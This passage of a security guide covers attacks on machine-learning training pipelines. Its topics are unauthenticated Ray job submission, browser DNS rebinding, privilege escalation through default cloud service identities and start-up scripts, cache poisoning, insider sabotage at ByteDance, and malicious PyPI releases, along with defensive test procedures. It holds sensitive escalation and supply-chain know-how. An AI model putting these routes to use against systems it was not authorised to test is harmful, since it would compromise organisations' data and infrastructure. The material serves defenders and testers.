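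Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that many users don't follow the instructions, and that the dispute does harm. A company can usually deal with a flaw by installing the fixed version, but CVE-2023-48022 had no fixed version, and attackers continued to exploit up-to-date releases. A scanner that matches version numbers against NVD's description could easily miss the problem, because the description lists only two old releases.

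Anyscale was right that a login can't replace a well-designed network boundary. Its fear that a login would give users false confidence is less persuasive after ShadowRay, because plenty of users were already confident without one. For a tester, the dispute mostly affects how to word the report. A finding that a pod in the marketing team's namespace ran a job as the fraud worker is harder to dismiss than "CVE-2023-48022 present", which the owner can answer by saying that the maintainers dispute the CVE.

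The promised login arrived in Ray 2.52.0 on November 26, 2025, almost two years after the promise. It requires every machine and user of the cluster to present a token, which is a long secret, but it was off by default. On the same day, the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2025-34351, which classified the unsafe default itself as a vulnerability, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The new entry lasted less than a week. The NVD history shows that VulnCheck marked it as rejected on December 2 at the request of MITRE, which helps to run the CVE programme. The stated reason was that the entry didn't identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. A later version of the notice adds that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, which remains in the database with the vendor's objection attached. Despite the rejection, a cluster running 2.52.0 with default settings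 would still run a stranger's job.

### When a web page can submit the job

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that weakens the argument for relying on network isolation alone. Many developers run Ray on their laptops, where its interface is supposed to accept connections only from the same machine. But the developer's browser also runs on that machine, and it runs code from the websites they visit. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the software making the request.

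OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an advisory in a public database of open-source software flaws, explains why this failed. Firefox and Safari let a web page change the label, although Chrome doesn't. Browsers also restrict how a page from one site can interact with another, but attackers can get around this with DNS rebinding. They point their site's name first at their own server and then at the victim's machine, so the browser treats the two as one site. A developer who opened a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement could end up running an attacker's commands. The flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affects all versions before 2.52.0.

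The attack also worked against Ray servers elsewhere on a private network, because the developer's browser sent the request. At the fraud company, a firewall might block every connection from the internet to the training cluster but correctly allow connections from the notebook user's laptop. An attacker's web page open on that laptop could then reach the cluster without stealing a credential.

On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of known exploited flaws and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA doesn't publish details of exploitation, so the listing shows that attacks have happened but not how many, or against whom. The article also distinguishes this flaw from the one behind ShadowRay, which needs a different remedy. Saglam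 (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, says that upgrading Ray to 2.52.0 is all that's needed to fix the browser flaw. An interface without a login stays open after the upgrade until someone turns on the token.

Saglam's advice differs considerably from Anyscale's position in 2023. He recommends tokens for development machines as well as production, and calls isolation and authentication complementary. He also points out that every machine and service inside the network boundary is, in effect, authorised to submit work.

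### Ray's default by late 2026

Authentication was still optional when Saglam wrote in August 2026. By mid-November, Ray's documentation described a two-stage change, so the default now depends on the version and how someone starts the cluster.

| Ray version | Default behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Ray has no token authentication |
| 2.52.0 up to 2.59 | Authentication is off |
| 2.59 up to 2.61 | Authentication is on when a script starts a local cluster; a local cluster started from the command line uses it only if a token already exists |
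| 2.61 onward | Authentication is on for every cluster |

The third row matters because a remote Ray cluster on any version before 2.61 may have no login, even if the developers' laptops do. If an engineer starts a cluster's main node from the command line and no token exists, Ray 2.59 logs a warning and runs without authentication. From 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, the same command fails until someone creates a token. An administrator can still turn authentication off, and Ray then warns that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

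Everyone shares one token, so Ray can't use it to tell the notebook user from the nightly trigger. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption. If the notebook user has the production cluster's token, they can still reach the worker. To prevent this, the fraud company could run separate clusters, with separate tokens, for experiments and nightly training. On Kubernetes, it could instead set Ray to use Kubernetes' role-based access control.

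Even a login that works as designed may have an undiscovered flaw. *GPUStack < 2.2.0*, an entry in testing company Pentest-Tools' vulnerability database, describes a flaw that lets an attacker bypass authentication in GPUStack, a program for managing pools of graphics processors. The flaw became public on November 4, 2026, and is already in CISA's catalogue. Testers should therefore check the version of every interface against current advisories, even when the interface requires a password.

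### Testing from each starting position

Testers begin by listing everything that can accept or start jobs. For the fraud company, this includes the orchestrator's dashboard and programming interface, the notebook servers, and any Ray installation on a developer's laptop. A company that uses Argo Workflows or Airflow would add that orchestrator's interface, and one that uses MLflow, which records training runs and can hold the model registry, would add its tracking server. Saglam suggests checking places that people forget, such as old container images and long-lived notebook environments, which may contain a Ray version that the company thinks it has replaced.

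From each starting position, testers first check whether they can connect. If they can, they try to submit a harmless marker job without a credential, then with an invalid one, and finally with a valid credential belonging to someone who shouldn't have access.

| Starting position | Should it reach the production interface? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | No | Public addresses on gateways and load balancers |
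| Office laptop with no role in the pipeline | No | The guest network and the company's remote-access connection |
| Notebook user's laptop | Only if the user's work requires it | The version of any local Ray, and whether other machines can connect to it |
| Notebook server | Only if the user's work requires it | Whether its service account can start containers |
| Pod in another team's namespace | No | Internal addresses that avoid the gateway |
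| Supplier's upload account | No | Whether the account can do anything except deliver files |

A scan from the internet covers only the first row. According to Ray's *Releases*, Ray has included a tool that looks for ports open to the public since version 2.11. It's worth running, but a clean result doesn't show whether the neighbouring pod can connect to Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend placing a proxy that checks authorisation in front of Ray's dashboard, but if a pod can connect directly to Ray's internal address, it bypasses the proxy. The testers should try both the proxy's address and Ray's internal one, and the company may need a network policy that lets only the proxy connect to Ray.

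The testers can check the laptop without building a malicious website. They can confirm that Ray is at 2.52.0 or later, uses a token, and has a dashboard that listens only for connections from the laptop itself. Saglam warns that a dashboard set to listen on every network connection is open to anything on the same office or home network.

A tester can get an authentication error even if the server never checked a credential. According to Ray's development documentation for 2.61, a client that expects to use a token but can't find one fails before it connects, so the tester sees an authentication error although the cluster never received the request. If the cluster has authentication turned off and the client sends a token, the cluster rejects the request with the same error that it gives for a missing token. A tester who tries only an invalid token could therefore conclude that an open cluster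 is protected. To avoid this, the tester has to turn authentication off in the client, so that a request with no token reaches the cluster. The cluster will run the marker job if it is open and refuse the request if it is protected.

The testers also need proof that the interface was working during the test, because a connection can fail when a firewall blocks it, when someone mistypes the address, or when the cluster isn't running. If the fraud company starts its training cluster shortly after midnight and shuts it down two hours later, a test at noon would find nothing to attack. While the cluster is running, someone with a valid credential should submit a marker job from an approved position and confirm that it succeeds. The testers then repeat the forbidden attempts within the same period.

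The company passes if that approved job runs, positions that shouldn't be able to connect can't, and the interface refuses every job sent without a suitable credential from positions that can connect. After each refusal, the testers also check the job history and logs for the marker, in case the job ran despite the error message. A refusal for another reason, such as a full cluster or a forbidden container image, doesn't count as a pass.

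If a neighbouring pod can connect but can't submit a job, authentication is working but the network isn't blocking the pod. The report should still include this as a finding, because a leaked token or a new way to bypass authentication would let that pod run code. The company should repeat the test after each upgrade, particularly the move to Ray 2.61. Machines without the right token will stop working after that move, and an engineer who needs to finish that night's training may turn authentication off.

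## What a training job is allowed to do: cloud identities and default permissions

A job-submission interface can check every login and still let people gain permissions nobody meant to give them. The submitter chooses the code, but the job runs as a service identity, which often has far more access than the submitter. At the fraud company, the notebook user can't open the full payment history but could submit a job that reads it and copies it elsewhere, because the training worker has access. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy attack, in which a program with many permissions uses them for someone who has few.

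### From a job to the data

The attacker starts with a valid login and permission to create a job. The cloud service runs the attacker's code on a machine that has a service identity. Like any training script, the code can get the identity's credentials from the metadata service, including a temporary token that the provider's other services accept. The code can use the token directly or send it to the attacker, who may be able to use it from another computer until it expires.

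Google Cloud and AWS each have a permission that should prevent this. To assign a particular identity to a job, users need permission to act as that identity (on Google Cloud) or to pass it to the job (on AWS). Researchers have found gaps in both systems. Some jobs receive a powerful identity by default. In other cases, a user can change the code after the provider's check.

### Google's default identity

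Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (November 2024) demonstrated this chain on Vertex AI. Using only the permission to create custom jobs, which run the customer's own code, the researchers submitted a job with a container image that gave them remote control of the worker. The job ran on machines that Google manages, as an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. That identity's credentials let them create storage buckets and read, write or delete any bucket in the project (a customer's grouping of related cloud resources). The researchers could also access all of the project's tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

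Unit 42 and SC Media both report that Google fixed this flaw and a related one that let a malicious model copy a project's other models. Neither describes the fix, which evidently left the default identity with broad access. As of July 2026, the Custom Code Service Agent can still create and delete buckets, change files, and read and alter BigQuery tables, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. The same page calls the job-creation permission "highly privileged" and warns that it "effectively grants editor-level access" to storage and BigQuery.

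*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, describes a way to reach the same identity without permission to create a job. On a Ray cluster hosted on Vertex AI, a user with the read-only Viewer role could click a link in Google's web console and get root access (full administrative control) to the cluster's main node. From there, the researchers obtained the Custom Code Service Agent's token, which gave them read and write access to storage and BigQuery.

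Google told the researchers that the service was working as intended, but passed their report to the product team. That answer is easier to defend for job creation than for the Viewer role. Administrators can read Google's warning before they grant permission to create jobs, but someone who grants a role called Viewer has no reason to expect that its holder can change data.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) found a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. Its default identity could read every bucket in the customer's project. The identity's token had scopes, which limit the services a token can be used with, broad enough to include Gmail and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. The identity would still have needed separate permission to open anyone's email or documents, and Google doesn't grant that by default. After Unit 42 reported its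 findings, Google explained the default identities more fully in its documentation and advised customers to replace them with their own.

Google Cloud offers the same option for training jobs. The customer creates a service account with only the necessary permissions and names it when starting the job. According to the documentation of Prefect, an orchestrator that can send jobs to Vertex AI, whoever submits the job needs permission to act as the named account, but if they leave the account blank, the job runs as the Custom Code Service Agent. Users may therefore need an extra permission to run a job under the restricted account instead of the default one, which has broader access.

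Creating an account with narrow permissions for the nightly job therefore wouldn't restrict the notebook user, who could submit a different job without naming an account. Google Cloud lets customers require a custom account for all work on a particular resource, such as a Ray cluster. Testers should check whether the user can avoid this rule by starting a job elsewhere in the same project.

### Start-up scripts on SageMaker

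On AWS, a user needs a permission called PassRole to assign a role to a machine. *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, by the Plerion researcher Grzelak, explains that AWS checks this permission only when someone sets the role. If another user can later change the code that the machine runs, that user gains the role's permissions without needing PassRole.

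SageMaker notebooks allow this through start-up scripts, which AWS calls lifecycle configurations. Teams use them to install software each time a notebook's machine starts. According to AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance*, the scripts run as root and have all the permissions of the notebook's role. An attacker who can attach a script to a colleague's notebook and restart it can therefore use the colleague's access to data.

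The attack Grzelak describes needs permission to create a start-up script and to stop, update and start the notebook. Hawkins gives a much broader minimum, an AWS policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. An auditor who searched only for accounts with that policy would miss accounts with only the narrower permissions. The policy may also be common, since Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* notes that SageMaker's Quick Setup grants it by default.

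Turning off root access for the notebook's users doesn't prevent this attack, because start-up scripts run as root regardless of the setting. AWS's *sagemaker-notebook-instance-root-access-check* describes an automatic check that flags notebooks whose users have root access. A notebook can pass this check and still run an attacker's script as root. Grzelak recommends treating permission to change start-up code as permission to run any code with the role. AWS advises customers to give this permission only to trusted administrators and to require approval for changes in production.

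### Amazon's default roles

An attacker who obtains a notebook's role can do only what the role allows, but AWS's default roles used to allow a lot. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* found that SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write files in every S3 bucket in the account. The default roles for Glue, which prepares data, and EMR, which processes large datasets, had full access to S3. The role that Ray creates when it starts a cluster on AWS did too.

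Many AWS services keep their scripts and templates in S3, so someone who can write to every bucket can often change code that other identities will run. In one of Aqua's tests, code running in SageMaker added a backdoor to Glue job scripts, where it would run with Glue's permissions. Aqua also describes how a user who could create Glue jobs and pass them the default role might become an administrator. The user's job would alter the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources, so that the next deployment created a role with full control of the account.

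Aqua says that developers often grant such broad access so that users don't have to specify which buckets a project needs. After Aqua reported the problem, AWS narrowed the default roles for SageMaker, Glue and EMR. It also emailed affected customers, telling them to correct their existing roles. The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025) covered the findings in May 2025, so testers should look closely at any role created before then. Ray's developers hadn't replied when Aqua published its study.

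### Azure's shared storage

In July 2025, Orca Security showed that an attacker could run code in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's equivalent service, without permission to submit a job. Azure kept a small script for each pipeline step in a storage account and ran it whenever the step was due. Orca's researcher created a test user who could only read and write that storage. When this user changed a script, the next scheduled job ran the altered version with the permissions of the machine's identity.

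Azure also turned on single sign-on by default, which let code on the machine act as the machine's creator. In Orca's test, the creator was an owner of the Azure subscription, the account that contains a customer's resources. The altered script used the creator's permissions to make the storage-only user an owner too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* calls the flaw critical, but Orca says the severity depends on the identity assigned to the machine.

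Microsoft replied that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage as equivalent to access to the machine. But it changed the service so that jobs use a snapshot of their code, which later edits in storage don't affect. It also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version.

The snapshots protect the code of pipeline steps, but testers should check notebooks separately. Azure keeps notebook files in a shared folder, and NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how someone with write access to the folder can insert code into another person's notebook. The code runs the next time the owner runs the whole notebook, or automatically if the notebook is scheduled. It may then be able to act as the owner or under the machine's identity.

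Azure's machine-learning compute has also had an undisputed vulnerability, CVE-2025-30390, listed in AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities. A faulty authorisation check let an authorised user gain extra permissions. A provider can correct such a check for all its customers at once, but it usually can't tell which permissions each customer's jobs need, so customers have to find overly broad roles themselves.

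### Credentials left in notebooks and settings

A job can also gain access through a password left where its code can read it. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, a data scientist's notebook contained the username and password for an MLflow server in plain text. The attackers used them to log in and download models from the server's registry. The permissions of the notebook's identity made no difference, because the password belonged to a separate system.

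Notebook files save output as well as code. If a researcher prints a key to check that it works and then edits that line, the key may remain in the saved output until the researcher clears the output or runs the code again. Testers should search saved output, along with job logs, environment variables and start-up scripts. AWS's *Customization of a SageMaker notebook instance using an LCC script* advises against keeping sensitive information in start-up scripts.

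Sometimes the platform itself stores credentials. Surana reported in *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* that Azure's machines had stored and logged credentials in plain text. A likely reason is that Azure's shared folder accepted only the storage account's name and access key, so any machine that used the folder needed the key (Surana, 2023, *Uncovering Azures Silent Threats*). NetSPI also found that anyone with write access to a workspace could retrieve the credentials for its data sources, including storage keys and database logins. Users with the read-only Reader role could too, until Microsoft fixed that flaw.

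Developers can avoid storing some of these credentials, because Google Cloud, like AWS, automatically gives training code the credentials of its service identity. For other systems, Hawkins recommends a secret manager, a service that stores passwords and releases them to approved programs. This keeps passwords out of notebooks, but any code in a job can still request the secrets the job's identity is allowed to read.

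### Calculating a user's effective permissions

A user's effective permissions are the user's own permissions plus those of every identity the user can make code run as. If P(u) is the set of the user's own permissions and P(s₁), P(s₂) and so on are the permissions of those identities, the effective permissions are:

E(u) = P(u) ∪ P(s₁) ∪ P(s₂) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means the result includes everything in any of the sets. The company then subtracts the permissions the user's work requires from that result, and whatever remains is excess access.

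The hard part is finding all the identities. A user may be able to use one by:

- submitting a job, with or without naming an identity
- changing the code, container image or start-up script of something that already runs as the identity
- writing to storage from which the identity loads code
- opening a command line on a machine that has the identity
- reading a password or key that belongs to it

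Each new identity may lead to others, so the tester repeats the search until it finds no more.

Suppose the notebook user at the fraud company can choose which identity a job runs as, and the training identity can use the key that signs finished models. Suppose an engineer has also put the customer database password in the worker's environment variables. The user then has the following effective permissions.

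| What the user can do | Where the permission comes from | Needed for experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit jobs | Own account | Yes |
| Read a sample of old payments | Own account | Yes |
| Write anywhere in the artifact bucket | Own account and training identity | Only in one folder |
| Read the full payment history | Training identity | No |
| Read the supplier's daily file | Training identity | No |
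| Sign a model as if the nightly run had produced it | Training identity | No |
| Query the customer database | Password in the worker's environment variables | No |

An access review limited to the user's account would show three permissions, but the user effectively has seven. Experiments require two of the seven in full and part of a third.

The company could create a separate identity for experiments that can only read the sample and write to one folder. That alone doesn't reduce the notebook user's access, because the user can still choose the training identity. The company also has to block that choice, make sure that a job with no named identity gets the experiment identity, and allow the user's own account to write only to the same folder. On Kubernetes, someone who can create pods in a namespace can generally run them as any service account in it, so experiments and nightly training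 need separate namespaces. The company should also remove the database password from the worker's settings, because a code contributor could still reach it even if the notebook user no longer can.

### Testing the result

A calculation based on roles can overstate what a user gains, because a token's scope may block some of the role's permissions. The Custom Code Service Agent's role includes permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but Shparaga and Hasson found that the token's scope blocked the use of that permission. The calculation can also leave out an identity or a stored password. The testers should therefore try the routes they have found, preferably in the copy of the pipeline.

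The testers first put a file of invented payments next to the copied payment history, with the same access rules. Logged in as the notebook user, they submit a harmless job that records the name of its identity and tries to read the invented file. The job doesn't need to print or save a token. They submit it once without naming an identity and once naming the training identity. They also try to add the same code to an existing job and to a colleague's start-up script.

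The company passes if it refuses each attempt, or if the code runs only as the experiment identity and can't read the file. The nightly job then has to read the same file. Otherwise, the earlier attempts may have failed only because someone mistyped the file's name.

The company should repeat the calculation whenever someone changes a role or adds a data source. It can automate most of this. The practical test matters most after larger changes, such as moving to a new orchestrator or a new version of the provider's service.

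### What tighter permissions cost researchers

Giving each job its own identity limits what an attacker can reach from any one job, but someone has to work out which permissions each job needs. Google also limits customers to 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service. A team with eight experiments of three steps each would need 24, so some jobs would have to share an account, perhaps those that use the same data. Even with a custom account, Google uses the default identity to access storage and BigQuery when a model scores a large batch of records at once.

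Researchers also have to wait for approval whenever they want to try a new dataset. If approval takes several days, they may ask for broad access in advance or reuse an identity that already works, and training jobs will again have more access than they need. Quick approval for low-risk data would help more than a stricter rule that people avoid.

Short-lived credentials take up less of researchers' time, because cloud providers usually renew them automatically. A long training run may still fail if its software keeps using an expired token. Short lifetimes mainly protect against someone who has copied a token to another computer, because an attacker whose code is still running in the job can request a new one. Hawkins also recommends expiry dates for the access tokens that people use to reach training systems, which researchers then have to replace from time to time.

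Blocking the metadata service stops training code from requesting credentials there, but the code may need them to load its data. The company could have a separate, trusted step copy the data to the worker before training starts. That takes time and disk space, and a researcher can't load another file halfway through a run. On Kubernetes, the company should also prevent pods from using the metadata service to get their node's identity, which may have more access than any single job needs. Blocking the metadata service doesn't remove the service account credentials that Kubernetes puts inside the pod, so the company has to deal with those separately.

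Restricting root access has a similar drawback. AWS gives notebook users root access by default because many of them need to install and test different software. A company that turns it off has to provide the packages researchers use and respond quickly when they ask for new ones.

The fraud company could avoid many of these delays by giving researchers a separate project that contains only sample data. Unit 42 recommends separating development from production, and the default identity in the researchers' project could not read the payment history unless someone gave it access to the production project. Researchers could then install software and start jobs freely. When an experiment succeeded, they would submit the code for review, and the nightly job would retrain the model on the full payment history.

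## Who can change the code and steps that run

Reviewing a researcher's code before the nightly job uses it is a good control, but it covers only part of what determines a run. The orchestrator also uses a pipeline definition, parameters and a schedule. It may reuse results from earlier runs, and it starts workers from container images that contain other people's packages. An attacker who can change any of these at the fraud company may not need to change the training code.

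### What determines a run

The table describes a typical arrangement. Orchestrators differ, so testers should confirm each row for the pipeline in front of them.

| Part of the run | Who can usually change it | When the change takes effect | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline definition | Code contributors, and anyone who can upload a definition to the orchestrator | The next run that uses the new version | A saved change in the repository, or only a new version in the orchestrator |
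| Parameters | Anyone who can start a run or edit its trigger | That run, or every scheduled run from then on | The settings stored with the run |
| Schedule | Anyone who can edit the trigger | The next scheduled time | An extra or missing run, and perhaps a log entry |
| Stored step results | Anyone who can write to the artifact bucket | The next time the orchestrator reuses the result | A storage log, if the company turned it on |
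| Training code | Code contributors, and anyone holding their access tokens | The next time the pipeline fetches the code | A saved change with an author and date |
| Packages | The packages' maintainers, and whoever edits the company's package list | The next installation | A version number in the installation log |
| Container images | Anyone who can upload images or edit the build | The next time a node downloads the image | An upload record in the image registry |

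Parameters deserve more attention than they usually get, because people often enter them when they start a run, and code review never covers them. If the minimum accuracy for release is a parameter, someone who can edit the nightly trigger could set it to zero. Another parameter might determine which folder the worker reads payments from, and they could change that too. Neither change would appear in the repository.

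An intruder can do harm by changing the schedule, without adding malicious code. Turning off the nightly trigger leaves an out-of-date fraud model in service. A trigger may also specify a particular version of the pipeline definition, and an intruder could switch it to a version from before the company added a check.

An altered container image might first run long after an intruder uploaded it, which can confuse an investigation. A node may keep a copy of the original image and reuse it for weeks, so the altered one might not run until the cluster adds a new node.

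### How a stored result outlasts the change

An orchestrator typically decides whether it can skip a step by comparing a description of the step, including its image name, command and inputs, with the descriptions of earlier steps. If it finds a match, it reuses the stored output. It doesn't normally check the contents of that output, or anything the description leaves out, such as a package the step downloads while it runs.

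Suppose one step in the fraud pipeline prepares last year's payments. On Monday, an engineer makes an approved change to the date range, so the step has to run again. An intruder has already moved the image's name to an altered copy that marks some fraudulent payments as legitimate. The step runs, and the orchestrator stores its output. On Tuesday morning, the intruder moves the name back to the original image. That night, the step's description matches Monday's, so the orchestrator skips the step, reuses the stored output and trains the model on the mislabeled payments. Anyone who inspects Tuesday's run will find approved code and an approved image. An intruder with write access to the bucket could get the same result more simply by overwriting the stored output.

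Steps that read the day's new payments run again every night because their inputs have changed. The danger is in steps whose inputs rarely change, because the pipeline keeps reusing their stored results. These are also the steps where reuse saves the most money. After an intrusion, the company therefore has to restore the code, delete every result stored since the intruder arrived, and run the pipeline once with reuse turned off.

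In December 2024, attackers used a cache in this way against Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, although the cache belonged to a software build and not a training pipeline. The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages, reports in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that the attackers tampered with a cache that the build used. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that the compromise was discovered after users noticed that the published package differed from the code on GitHub.

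The project's signed publishing records showed that the first malicious releases had come through its normal workflow, which limited the search to the repository and the build. The attackers then published a second set with an old access token that nobody had revoked, and those releases had no matching records. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when building and publishing releases.

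### From a code repository to a worker

If a pipeline automatically fetches the latest code, anyone who can change the repository can run code on the worker. Hawkins describes how his team did this to a client. With a stolen token for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service, the testers searched for repositories containing MLflow project files, which list the commands that start a training job. They changed one to give them remote control of the machine that ran it. The client's automation fetched the file and ran it on a SageMaker machine, so the testers got into AWS without an AWS login.

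Hawkins adds that changing an ordinary Python script would have worked too. The attack also works if staff fetch the code by hand, though the attacker may have to wait longer. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have made the stolen token much less useful, unless its owner could override the rule. The company could also set its pipeline to fetch one approved version of the code instead of the latest.

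Review can come too late if an automated job runs the proposed code before anyone approves it. Researchers showed this in January 2024 with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The PyTorch project ran some automated jobs on its own machines. GitHub deletes the machines it supplies after each job, but a project's own machine may serve many jobs, as DevClass explains. An attacker's program can therefore stay on it and interfere with later jobs.

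The researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, began by correcting a typo in PyTorch's repository. According to Willison (2024), this made them contributors, and GitHub then ran automated jobs on changes they proposed later without a maintainer's approval. In their own account, which PyCoder's Weekly reproduces, the researchers say the credentials they hoped to reach from the build machine included AWS keys and GitHub tokens. Praetorian, the security company behind the research, says the attack would have let them change PyTorch's main code and publish malicious releases.

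They recommended that projects require approval for all outside collaborators, not just first-time contributors. Strangers can't propose changes to the fraud company's private repository, but employees from other teams might be able to. Its testers should check whether a proposal from such an employee starts a job before anyone approves it, and what credentials are on the machine that runs the job.

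### The ByteDance intern

An insider may already have permission to edit training code. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The intern worked on the advertising technology team.

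By then, posts on Chinese social media were claiming that the intern had disrupted a training run on more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses in the millions, according to it-daily's *ByteDance fires intern for AI sabotage*. Futurism mentions a rumour that the intern had gone to jail. ByteDance called the reports exaggerated. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, it denied that the damage exceeded $10 million or that the incident affected a system with thousands of processors, and said its commercial operations and large language models were unharmed. It also said it had informed the intern's university. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless gave the $10 million figure as fact.

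ByteDance later sued the former intern, alleging that they tampered with code in June and July because they were unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* reports that a Beijing court accepted the case on November 25, 2024.

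Only the dismissal is certain, because the rest is one side's account. In October, ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Its claim in court is about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million, although a company may not be able to claim everything it lost. The motive is the same in the rumour and the lawsuit.

If ByteDance's allegation is correct, someone junior interfered with training over two months. To test for this, the fraud company should give one tester a real data scientist's permissions and see what the tester can change in a colleague's training job without anyone else's approval.

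### Malicious packages

Most training code depends on packages that outsiders maintain, and a worker that installs the latest versions can receive new code even when nobody at the company has changed anything.

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public Python package index. PyTorch distributed a package with the same name from its own index to people who used its nightly test versions, but Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence. As a result, people who installed the Linux nightly version between December 25 and 30 got the malicious package. When imported, it sent out the machine's environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch renamed its package and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have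 deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

The attacks of 2026 mostly used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of genuine packages. One chain of attacks began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run during their builds. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* describes how, on March 19, attackers used a stolen token to alter 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made build step. A tag is a name that its owner can move to different code, so even projects that had specified a version by its tag ran the attackers' code.

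One victim was LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. Its build installed the newest version of Trivy every time without checking the file, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The attackers took credentials from the build and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the later version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters. A training worker with this version installed would have run the malware even if the training code never used LiteLLM.

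People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates from this that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations didn't specify a version. LiteLLM's own container image specified a version for each package it needed and was not affected, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

The attack closest to model training came on April 30, when someone published two malicious versions of Lightning, a framework for organising PyTorch training code. The malware started as soon as a program imported Lightning, which a training script normally does in its first few lines, and it looked for AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub credentials. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa found that neither version had a matching release or build on GitHub, and that whoever built them had used a different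 version of Python from the one the project normally uses. The attacker had probably used a valid publishing credential and bypassed the project's build, so even a careful review of Lightning's source code would not have revealed the malware.

A company looking for these versions should search for both "lightning" and "pytorch-lightning". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) lists them under "pytorch-lightning", but Costa found that the attacker had uploaded only "lightning". The cause was still under investigation when Lightning's maintainers last updated the advisory, on May 12.

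Whether a nightly pipeline installs a malicious release depends partly on luck. If nightly jobs were spread evenly around the clock, about one in ten of those that installed the latest version of LiteLLM would have installed the malicious releases in March. Attackers also published a malicious version of elementary-data, a data-monitoring package, which stayed available for about twelve hours, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*. Under the same assumption, half of the nightly jobs that installed the latest version of that package would have installed the malicious one. A container image built with either malicious release would still have contained it after PyPI removed it.

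### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version on October 21. LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" that version.

*Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that began in May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to get a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation. The attacker used that token to run jobs in internal repositories that collected two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those jobs within minutes.

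Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the team had relaxed the rule to release bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On October 21, the attacker overrode the protection on the release code and changed the source repository from "BerriAI/litellm" to the lookalike "Berri-AI/litellm". The attacker then started the release with one stolen token, approved it with another, and deleted the run records after the release was out.

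PyPI blocked the package after an hour and 44 minutes. The container images took longer to fix because the attacker's build had also taken over general tags such as "latest" and "main-stable", so users could receive the new version without asking for it. The official source code for that version contained no malware, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

Requiring two accounts protects against one dishonest engineer but doesn't guarantee that two people are involved. LiteLLM's earlier rule was much stronger because an attacker outside the office couldn't use the office device. LiteLLM has since stopped signing images with a stored key, so there is no longer such a key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release pipeline could presumably still get a valid signature.

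Attackers are still using this method. In November 2026, they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework within about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

### What four controls stop

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a package or image to use. A private package mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it has approved.

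| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions, with hashes | New releases, replaced files and moved tags | A version that was already malicious when someone pinned it; old flaws that the company is slow to fix |
| Required review | One stolen token or one insider changing the repository | Changes made outside the repository; one attacker with two accounts; an administrator who can override the rule |
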